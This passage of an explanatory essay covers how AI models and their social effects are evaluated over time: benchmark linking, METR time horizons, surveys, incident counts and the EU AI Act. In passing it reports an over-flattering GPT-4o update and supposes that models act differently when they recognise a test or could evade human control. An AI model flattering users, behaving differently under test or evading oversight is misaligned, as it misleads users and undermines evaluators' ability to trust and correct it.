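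The questions should also stay the same between tests, and the evaluators should keep them secret so that they don't get into training data. Whenever someone finds a regression, the evaluators should add questions that reveal it, so that the same problem can't return unnoticed. Anthropic's check for stray characters is an example. Some questions will eventually become too easy or out of date, and replacing them makes it harder to compare scores over the years.

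Capability and safety need separate test sets, because in a combined score an improvement in mathematics can cancel out a decline in refusing dangerous requests. The safety set also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. Without them, a model that refused everything would get full marks.

Evaluators should decide before an update how large a decline will trigger an investigation. Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring as starting by defining expected behaviour and an acceptable range around it. The range can't be too narrow. If a team checks 20 measures every week at the usual 5 percent level, it will get about one false alarm a week and may soon start ignoring the alarms. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each alarm reduces this to about one every 20 weeks, but the team will also miss more real problems.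 If one test detects a certain decline 80 percent of the time, both tests will detect it only 64 percent of the time. For serious harms, such as instructions for making weapons, it makes more sense to accept the false alarms and investigate even a single bad answer.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but a raw count is hard to interpret because people complain more when complaints are in the news. A gradual release helps if the developer assigns users to the old or new version at random, because publicity and changes in what people ask should then affect both groups about equally. Suppose each group has 100,000 conversations, and users report 80 problems with the old version and 120 with the new one. If the reports are independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about √(80 + 120) ≈ 14, so a difference of 40 is a good reason to stop the release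 and read the complaints.

Users won't report a regression they enjoy. Many people presumably liked GPT-4o's flattery, since the update did well in the A/B test. The students who got complete answers from GPT Base had little reason to complain, although they later did worse on their exam. If an update made a tutoring product give away answers more often, its ratings might well improve, and the school would need another exam without AI to find out whether students were learning less.

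## Comparing results over years as tests and society change

A developer can check an update by giving the old and new versions the same questions. This stops working over several years, because questions that challenge one year's models may be trivial for models released two years later. Some questions also leak into training data, and test makers correct or replace others. Surveys and official counts also become harder to compare over time, as people come to mean something different by "using AI" or get better at noticing harm. A trend over several years therefore reflects changes in the measure as well as changes in the models or society.

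### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, because leading models already scored above 90 percent on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. In January 2025, the best result on the full set was 8.0 percent, by OpenAI's o1. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmark's makers also released a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026.

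Models clearly improved a great deal between the first two results, but the 66-point difference doesn't measure the improvement precisely, because Fable 5.2 could use tools while the 2025 models answered from a standard prompt. Even the January 2025 results weren't all comparable, since o3-mini, which scored 13.4 percent, couldn't read images and answered only the text questions.

The 8 percent was also low partly by design. Phan and colleagues accepted a question only if several leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and experts chose among those. This kind of filter puts the models used in it at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models each answer 30 of 100 candidate questions correctly, with 15 of those in common. If the organisers drop every question that the first model gets right, it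 scores zero on the remaining 70, while the second still gets 15 right, or 21 percent. This is one reason the first few points of improvement on such a benchmark mean little, and Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

Test questions that leak into training data can inflate the scores of later models, as probably happened with GSM8K. The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, but Phan and colleagues kept a private set to check for this.

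Scores on a refined version of a test belong in a new series. Suppose a tenth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, and a model truly gets 75 percent of questions right. It will score about 67.5 percent, because it loses marks for correct answers to the flawed questions. Fixing the key would raise its score by 7.5 points. If the makers also removed easy questions, the score might fall instead. The 68 percent on HLE-Diamond therefore isn't comparable with the 8 and 74.2 percent until someone runs the same models on both versions with the same tools.

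### Linking tests through shared models

Running some models on both the old and the new test is also the basis of a more general method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a score depends on the gap between a model's ability and the test's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* controls how steeply scores rise with ability. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50 percent.

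The formula also shows how saturation works. Take a test with D = 0 and a = 1, and let a model's ability rise from 0 to 5 in equal steps. Its score goes from 50 percent to 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99 percent. The first step adds 23 points and the last adds only one, well within the margin of error on a 500-question test, so progress would appear to have stopped. Real tests can level off even earlier, because mistakes in the answer key put the maximum below 100 percent. Guessing has a similar effect at the bottom, since a model that knows nothing gets about 25 percent on a four-choice test. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) compares formulas with and without an allowance for guessing, and finds that extra terms don't consistently improve the fit.

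To see how the linking works, suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both:

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 |

With a = 1 for both tests, the formula rearranges to C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)). Setting the old test's difficulty to 0 fixes the scale, so model A's score of 50 percent gives it an ability of 0 and model B's 88 percent gives it an ability of 2. B's 27 percent on the new test puts its ability 1 below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. Model C's 73 percent puts its ability 1 above the difficulty, at 4. This method allows A and C to be compared even though they never took the same test. It also predicts that C would have scored 98 percent on the old test and A about 5 percent on the new one, so neither test alone could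 have measured the whole improvement well.

All estimates for the new test depend on B's results, and they are less reliable if B scored near the top of the old test. Raising B's old score from 88 to 89 percent would increase its estimated ability by 0.1, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent would increase it by 0.7. The estimates for the new test and for every model that took only that test would rise by the same amount. Developers therefore need to introduce a replacement while the old test still separates the best models.

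Ho and colleagues applied the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The yearly rate appeared to almost double in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69. However, when the researchers tried their method on artificial data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. Epoch AI, a research group where several of the team work, later found an acceleration on three measures. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

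Comparing speeds of progress also requires a scale with equal steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as a thermometer does. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but nobody has shown that moving from 1 to 2 on a capability scale is the same improvement as moving from 3 to 4. If Lewis is right, a linked scale can still show that model C is better than model A, but the claim that progress doubled in speed depends partly on which scale the researchers chose.

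### When one number isn't enough

The linking formula gives each model a single ability score, which Ho and colleagues accept is a simplification. It works fairly well on benchmarks with many results, but some companies' models are consistently better at certain kinds of task. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

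Specialisation can distort a whole trend if it affects the model that links two tests. In the example above, suppose the new test is about programming and model B's programming ability is 1 unit above its general ability. B then scores 50 percent on the new test instead of 27. The formula gives the test a difficulty of 2 instead of 3, which lowers model C's estimated ability from 4 to 3. Progress from A to C looks a quarter smaller, although neither model has changed. Linking the tests through several models from different companies would reduce this error.

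Researchers can also estimate several abilities at once. With two abilities, the chance of answering a question correctly becomes:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each, and d is how easy the question is. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) instead uses one overall ability for each model, but also places models and questions on a kind of map, where a model is more likely to answer nearby questions correctly than its overall ability would suggest.

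*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) first estimates a separate ability for each of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks, then looks for patterns across the eight. This method requires each question to depend on only one ability. If a question about harmful requests also depends on truthfulness, the estimate mixes the two. Safety estimates could then rise over time because models became more truthful, even if they handled harmful requests the same way as before.

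Adding abilities to a formula doesn't always improve it, because each one adds numbers to estimate from the same data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that a single-ability formula often does better when only a few tests are available, while a standard formula with several abilities does well with more tests and questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tried formulas with two and three abilities on 15 smaller benchmarks and got generally unstable estimates. For results spanning several years, publishing separate trend lines for programming, images and safety, each linked through many models, may be safer than fitting a complicated formula to sparse results.

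### METR's time horizons

METR, the organisation behind the software developer trials, measures ability in units that are easier to understand. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate comes from fitting a curve:

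chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, with the logarithm of t as the difficulty.

A model with a horizon of 12 hours would fail half of all 12-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with a task of that length. It also doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. The model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is only about 1.2 hours when h = 12 hours and β = 0.6.

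*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Going from 1 to 27 hours in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months. This needn't match the 3.6-month figure, because a fitted trend uses many models and the 1-hour and 27-hour horizons come from different tasks.

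METR has had to change its tasks as models improved. METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January but didn't retest the models from before 2023, so it combined their old results with later models' results on the new tasks. The combined series had the same doubling time over the whole period as the original, 196 days. That is good evidence that the new tasks didn't create the long-run trend, although it can't rule out that they changed the most recent part of it.

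Individual horizons are much less certain. METR (2026) explained in March that its set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the uncertainty was often a factor of two in each direction. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the total, reduced this to about 7. Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's horizon. When the analyst assumed that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the estimate for long tasks.

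METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. A large systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks would change the growth rate. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its fastest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the available data.

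Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose steadily with length. So moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that an unusually fast stretch of the curve may come from how difficulty changes with task length rather than from faster progress.

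Longer tasks also take more work to build. Timing three people on each of 40 tasks that take a 40-hour working week would need 4,800 hours of skilled work. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the longest task in METR's set is four times the current horizon, the best model's horizon will reach that length in only about seven months.

Work that requires judgement is harder still to track, because nobody can score it automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such ratings can be hard to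 compare across years, because raters may change their idea of a useful evaluation as they see better ones. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so results can shift as models get better at recognising tests.

Critics argue that trends on test tasks exaggerate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted linked benchmark scores into time horizons and compared them with figures for real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

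This is a serious objection to using the charts to forecast automation, but the ratio combines two problems. Real work is messier than test tasks, and converting a model's ability into a horizon magnifies small errors. In Ho and colleagues' version, adding 0.19 to a model's ability doubles its horizon. Even a true 33-fold gap, if it stayed constant, would amount to about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. But four months is a short period, and employees may have given models harder work as the models improved.

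### Surveys and incident counts

Survey researchers can link old and new questions by asking both in the same year, much as test makers link benchmarks. Suppose researchers asked people in 2025 whether they had used a chatbot in the past month, and 30 percent said yes. In 2026 they asked instead about "any AI tool, including AI features in search engines, phones or office software", and 55 percent said yes. Use seems to have risen by 25 points, but these two results can't show how much of the rise came from the new wording. If the researchers had also put the old question to a random half of the 2026 sample and 38 percent had said yes, they could attribute 8 points to more people using chatbots and the other 17 to the broader question.

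Even when a survey question's wording stays fixed, the meaning of its words can change. In 2023 "using AI" mostly meant opening a chatbot. Someone who reads an AI summary above their search results in 2026 may not think of that as using AI, and may answer no to a question they would have answered yes to when such summaries were new. Questions about specific actions, such as "Did you ask a chatbot for medical advice last week?", keep their meaning longer.

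A yes-or-no question can also saturate. Once 95 percent of workers say they use AI, the figure has almost no room to rise, even if many of them go from using it to correct an email to giving it a day's work. The share of hours or tasks that involve AI would still show the change. Researchers need to start asking about hours before the yes-or-no question stops being informative, for the same reason that test makers need an overlap between benchmarks.

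With incident counts, as with Japan's data-leak reports, the difficulty is that reporting habits can change:

reports = harmful events × share reported

If 1,000 harmful events happen in one year and people report 10 percent of them, there are 100 reports. If 1,200 happen two years later and people report 25 percent, there are 300 reports. Reports have tripled, while harm has risen by a fifth. If people also used the product three times as much in the later year, harm per use fell by 60 percent. A newspaper could truthfully print that reports tripled, a regulator might care most about the rise in total harm, and the developer would probably prefer the fall in harm per use.

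Researchers can estimate what share of incidents is reported by comparing two independent lists. Suppose one database contains 200 incidents, an insurer's records contain 150, and 30 appear in both. The insurer's records then include 30 of the database's 200 cases, or 15 percent. If they include the same share of all cases, the total is 150 / 0.15 = 1,000. This estimate is usually too low, because a serious incident is more likely to appear on both lists than a minor one. But if researchers repeat it every year with the same two sources, and those sources keep the same definition of an incident, they can tell whether a rising count reflects more harm or more reporting.

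### Reading a capability trend beside a harm trend

Even when both series are measured well, the effects of a new capability may appear late, and people may respond in ways that reduce them. The table below gives invented figures for telephone fraud that uses AI-generated voices. The second column shows how many of a fixed set of simulated scams the best available model can carry out. The share of victims who report the crime comes from a yearly victim survey.

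| Year | Simulated scams completed | Reports | Share reported | Estimated cases | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | 60% | 120 | 10% | 1,200 | – |
| 3 | 80% | 450 | 15% | 3,000 | Criminals start selling ready-made tools |
| 4 | 90% | 600 | 25% | 2,400 | Banks start delaying large transfers |
| 5 | 95% | 540 | 30% | 1,800 | More banks join |

In year 2, the model's score had tripled, but estimated cases had risen by only a fifth. Someone comparing the two columns might have dismissed the test as a false alarm. The large rise in cases came a year later, when criminals who couldn't build their own tools could buy them. The test gave a useful warning of that rise but couldn't show when it would happen.

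In year 4, reports rose by a third, from 450 to 600, but a larger share of victims were reporting, so estimated cases fell by 20 percent. The banks' delays had probably stopped many real scams. The model completed more scams in tests than ever, so the fall in cases doesn't mean that it had become less dangerous. If a bank dropped its delays because of the lower figure, fraud might well rise again. To estimate how much the delays helped, researchers could compare customers of banks that introduced them early with customers of banks that waited.

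By year 5 the capability test is nearly saturated. A model that completes 95 percent of the simulated scams could become much more persuasive without scoring higher. Evaluators should already have added harder scams, such as ones aimed at people who know about cloned voices, and run the year 4 and year 5 models on both the original and the harder set.

Five years of data can't establish the length of the delay. An analyst who tries delays of zero, one, two and three years will probably find one at which the columns seem to move together, even if only by chance. The result is more convincing if the analyst states in year 2 how long criminals are likely to need and what rise would count as confirmation, then waits for the figures. The estimated cases also count only fraud victims, so they leave out the customers whose honest transfers take an extra day because of the defence against scams.

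## The argument for evaluating at both levels, and the objections

When Chang and colleagues called for evaluation at both levels in 2023, they gave reasons for testing models but said little about why anyone should measure effects on society. The evidence that researchers have collected since then supports an argument with five premises:

1. Decisions about a model, such as whether to release, buy, restrict or withdraw it, should depend on its expected effects.
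2. Task-level tests give the earliest evidence of what the model can do.
3. Its effects also depend on how people use it, how many people use it, whether its errors coincide with those of other systems, and how people adapt. Scores don't determine any of these.
4. Researchers can estimate these effects well enough, and soon enough, for someone to act on the results.
5. Models and societies change, so results at both levels go out of date.

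If all five are true, people making decisions about a widely used model need task-level tests before release and measurements of its effects afterwards, and both need to be repeated.

The third premise has the most direct evidence. In the medical-advice trial, models did well on their own, but people using them did not. The research on monoculture and persuasion also supports the premise.

Some people would reject the first premise as stated. An employer that secretly reads its staff's chatbot conversations arguably wrongs them even if nothing bad follows. But the argument only requires that effects be one important consideration, which few people deny. The effects counted should also include the benefits people lose when a company delays a useful model.

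One test of whether an evaluation is worth doing is whether any possible result would change what someone does. If a school will buy a tutoring product whatever a trial finds, the trial can't improve that decision.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticised the prime-number test of GPT-4, also object more broadly to how people use task-level safety tests. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024), they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people will use it.

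Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is in the attachment, which is not part of the model's input. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory biology. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help a disinformation campaign, because true but misleading stories can do more damage than false ones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found a 50-fold difference for vaccine hesitancy.

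They accept that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, in any context. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

This is a good objection to treating a passed test as proof that a model is safe, but it does not refute the second premise. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend attacking models in tests to get early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do, such as carry out automated cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute's network test in December 2026 gave that kind of warning.

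A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is useful to make models refuse some requests, so the two sides differ mostly in emphasis.

The argument from missing context has become weaker since models began to work as agents. A model that writes one email doesn't have the attachment in its context, but an agent that writes the email, builds the attachment and logs in with the stolen password has most of the crime in its context. A criminal could still divide the work among several agents, or use a model without safeguards, so email scanners remain necessary.

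Some dangers also don't depend much on the setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two traditions. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers on the most advanced models usually study dangers that aren't tied to one application, such as whether a model could evade human control. That would be dangerous in a bank or a hospital, so it makes sense to test for it before anyone knows where people will use the model.

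### When capability alone justifies precautions

An objection to the third premise is that for the worst kinds of misuse, a developer may know enough from capability alone. This is the reasoning behind capability thresholds, which several developers include in their safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which the company commits to adding safeguards or holding the model back. The expected harm from a dangerous use is roughly:

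expected harm = chance that the model can help × chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds × severity

If good tests show that the model can't help, the first factor is close to zero, and the developer doesn't need to estimate the others. If the model can help and the severity is enormous, rough estimates of the other factors may be enough. For example, if a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, it is worth the money whenever the yearly chance of an attack is above 1 in 10,000, so the developer would make the same decision whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

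Waiting for better evidence is also a bad option, because the missing evidence would be a catastrophe that had already happened. If the company has let people download the model, it can't take it back.

Thresholds have to be well below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows more than threefold in six months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2), so a developer that tests twice a year would need to set its threshold at less than a third of the task length it considers dangerous.

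Developers can therefore act against rare, extreme and irreversible harms before measuring anything in society, as the objection says. But the objection doesn't show that scores determine effects, because someone still has to judge how many people might attempt an attack and how bad it would be. Precautions also have social effects. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block questions from some biology students, and the developer can find out how many students are affected only by observing how people use the product.

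The shortcut also fails for less extreme harms. A head teacher who knows that a model can write a school essay still doesn't know whether to ban it, because students may use it to cheat, to learn, or both.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to compare a model with a world without AI or with what is already available. Narayanan and Kapoor favour estimating marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technology. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from intimate images made without people's consent. The judgement about software flaws is a poor guide to today's models, some of which can break into simulated company networks unaided.

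Reporting only marginal risk can also make a large shared problem look like many small ones. If each of ten releases raises the number of attacks by 7 percent, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but attacks nearly double. It is therefore sensible to report total risk as well. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report covered both marginal and total risk.

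### Late evidence, mixed causes and disputed values

The fourth premise is the weakest of the five. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology, described the basic difficulty around 1980: nobody knows a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to change.

How serious this is depends on the effect. OpenAI noticed the over-flattering GPT-4o within three days and could restore the old version. A loss of junior jobs may take years to show up in payroll data, and by then firms will have reorganised around the new tools. So the premise is true of some effects but doubtful for others.

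It also depends on how quickly people adopt AI. Suppose a study takes 18 months from its first data to publication. If the share of firms that rely on AI agents rises by 10 percentage points a year, another 15 percent of firms will have adopted them by the time the study appears. At 40 points a year, another 60 percent will have.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will come more slowly, limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who stop the analysis there. They want to study the bottleneck itself and ask whether drug testing could be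 faster.

If they are right, societal-level evaluators have more time than benchmark scores suggest. They may be wrong about the speed, particularly if AI takes over much of AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended work. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. But METR's staff rated newer models as borderline adequate at designing evaluations, a task that models had clearly failed a year earlier, so AI is improving at open-ended work too. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly, which should help show how fast it is improving.

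Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience partly answers the objection that causes are hard to separate, because many defences work whatever the cause. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the decision. When reports of data leaks in Japan rose fivefold in a month, a company had good reason to check its security without knowing how many attackers had used AI, but a government considering restrictions on AI models would need to know much more about the cause.

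Contested values are a different kind of problem, because more data won't resolve them. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that evaluation is never neutral, since someone has to choose what to measure and what counts as good enough. This applies to task-level tests too, because deciding which requests a model should refuse is a value judgement.

Evaluators can still show how much a decision depends on the disagreement. Imagine an AI tutor that raises exam results by 3 points for 80 percent of students and lowers them by 6 points for the rest. The average change is:

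0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = +1.2 points

A school that counts each lost point the same as each gained point would use the tutor. A school that cares more about the students who lose points would still use it unless it gave their losses more than twice the weight, since at exactly twice the weight the gains and losses cancel out. Two teachers who disagree about the tutor can then argue about that weight, and they may find that they agree on the decision. They could not see this choice if the evaluator had published only the average.

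### The cost of doing it again

Few people dispute that results expire, but the practical objection is that nobody can afford to keep replacing them. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) report that running the benchmark suite HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 for access to the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the researchers running it use their models free. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours.

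Studies with people aren't always expensive by comparison. At £2.25 per person, payments to the 1,298 participants in the medical-advice trial would come to about £2,900, although the doctors' and researchers' time surely cost far more. A study that follows workers or students for a year would be more expensive.

The answer is to repeat different evaluations at different rates. Repeating a test after an update is worthwhile if:

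p × L × d > C

Here p is the chance that the update caused a serious regression, L is the damage per day, d is how many days sooner the test would reveal it, and C is the cost of the test. With a 5 percent chance, damage of $100,000 a day and ten days saved, the left side is $50,000. A developer should run a $5,000 set of automated tests after every such update, but not a $500,000 trial. The trial makes more sense after a major change, or when the cheap tests show that the model has started to treat users differently. It may also be due when users change how they use the same model, for example if they stop checking its answers.

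This leaves open who should pay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful ones, but that the law has no way to make them. Requiring developers to fund independent studies of widely used products could be one way to share the cost, as long as they couldn't control the findings.

### How far the comparison with drugs and cars goes

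The drug and car industries test products before sale and monitor them afterwards, and Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI needs a similar system. Drug companies start with laboratory work and move to people in stages, so that a dangerous drug harms as few patients as possible. But trials can miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in 1 of every 10,000 patients, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people will miss it 74 percent of the time.

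Regulators therefore also collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after approval. Reports to a US database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. This led to a warning and different dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Reports can also improve how later products are tested before approval. After a database of medical-device failures showed that some devices worked less well for certain racial groups, health officials wrote new guidance on whom to include in trials.

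The history of car safety shows how what evaluators measure can change. Early efforts focused on drivers, with licences and laws against drunk driving. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects people in a crash, which made manufacturers responsible too. European rules later extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists. The US road-safety agency estimated that vehicle safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

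Both examples support evaluating before and after release, but the comparison fails for general-purpose models in several ways. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions at particular doses, whereas a chatbot has no fixed purpose. Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but almost every use of a chatbot would be unapproved. Running a 1,540-person trial for each of 100 common uses would require 154,000 participants and would still miss uses nobody had thought of.

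A drug also stays the same during and after a trial, but developers update chatbots so often that the results of a year-long trial could apply to a version that no longer exists.

Medical records usually show who took a drug and when. Without similar records of AI use, a thousand reports of bad advice can't show whether people who use a chatbot are worse off than people who don't. Cars and vaccines also affect people who never chose them, but an AI system can harm people because it resembles other systems. For example, a trial of one hiring tool can't detect whether similar tools all reject the same applicants.

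Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, rejects the comparison more generally. One good reason to reject it is that a model can have large effects before anyone sells it. Developers use unreleased models in their own research, whereas a drug in a laboratory doesn't help its makers invent the next one. Testing immediately before public release would be too late to catch harm from this internal use.

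In one respect, AI is easier to manage than cars. OpenAI replaced the over-flattering GPT-4o for its users in about a day, while a car recall requires owners to take their cars to a garage. Developers can't do this for models that people have downloaded.

The comparison works best for products with a stated purpose. A health service could require a trial of a chatbot that advises patients, because the service knows who will use it and what a good result is. A general-purpose model can be part of thousands of products. Its developer can test it for dangers common to all of them, then improve the tests based on people's experiences with the model. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of code that works but that users often misunderstand. Developers could respond by testing whether a model's code is readable as well as whether it runs.

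### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act combines both levels, though it is much more specific about tests of the model. Under the Act, a systemic risk must come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model.

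As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can designate other models based on criteria that include how many businesses and individuals use them, which brings the law closer to the third premise. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing such thresholds on training compute, and called the 10²⁶ threshold that policymakers seemed to favour in 2024 rather arbitrary. Compute is at best a guide to a model's capability, and capability is an incomplete guide to its effects.

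Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of models with systemic risk to do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
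- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The first duty mainly requires task-level evaluation. The second and third cover the model's effects, since a developer can't properly assess the risks of using a model without considering how people use it. But the article doesn't require a trial with users or a comparison group, so two companies could both claim to comply after doing very different amounts of work.

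### Who can see what

No single organisation has all the data that evaluation at both levels needs.

| Evaluator | Can usually see | Usually can't see | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unreleased models, users' conversations, results of product changes | Users' later health, exam results or wages | It sells the product |
| Government | Tax, health and crime records, compulsory incident reports | Conversations and unreleased models, unless a law or agreement gives access | It may lack technical staff or act slowly |
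| Outside researchers | Public products and the results of their own trials | Company logs and unreleased models | They depend on funders and on products that can change mid-study |
| Evaluators working inside a company | Internal data and staff | Whatever the company withholds, and most effects on users | The company may control what they publish |

Developers are best placed to examine a model, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they may not want to examine it too closely. If a test shows that a model writes dangerous text, the company can train it to stop and avoid bad publicity. But if a test shows that criminals could use the model's ordinary abilities to run an effective attack, the company may have no fix and would have to admit that it knowingly released such a model, so it is safer for the company not to run that test.

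Outside evaluators have less reason to avoid bad news, but they can also be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor note that until 2024 much of the evidence on language models and biological weapons came from groups funded by the same few organisations in the effective altruism movement. Using several evaluators with different funders would reduce this problem.

### METR's review of Anthropic

A recent test of outside access is METR's examination of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It evaluated an effect on an institution, although that institution was the model's developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

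METR's team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw figures on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. Still, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

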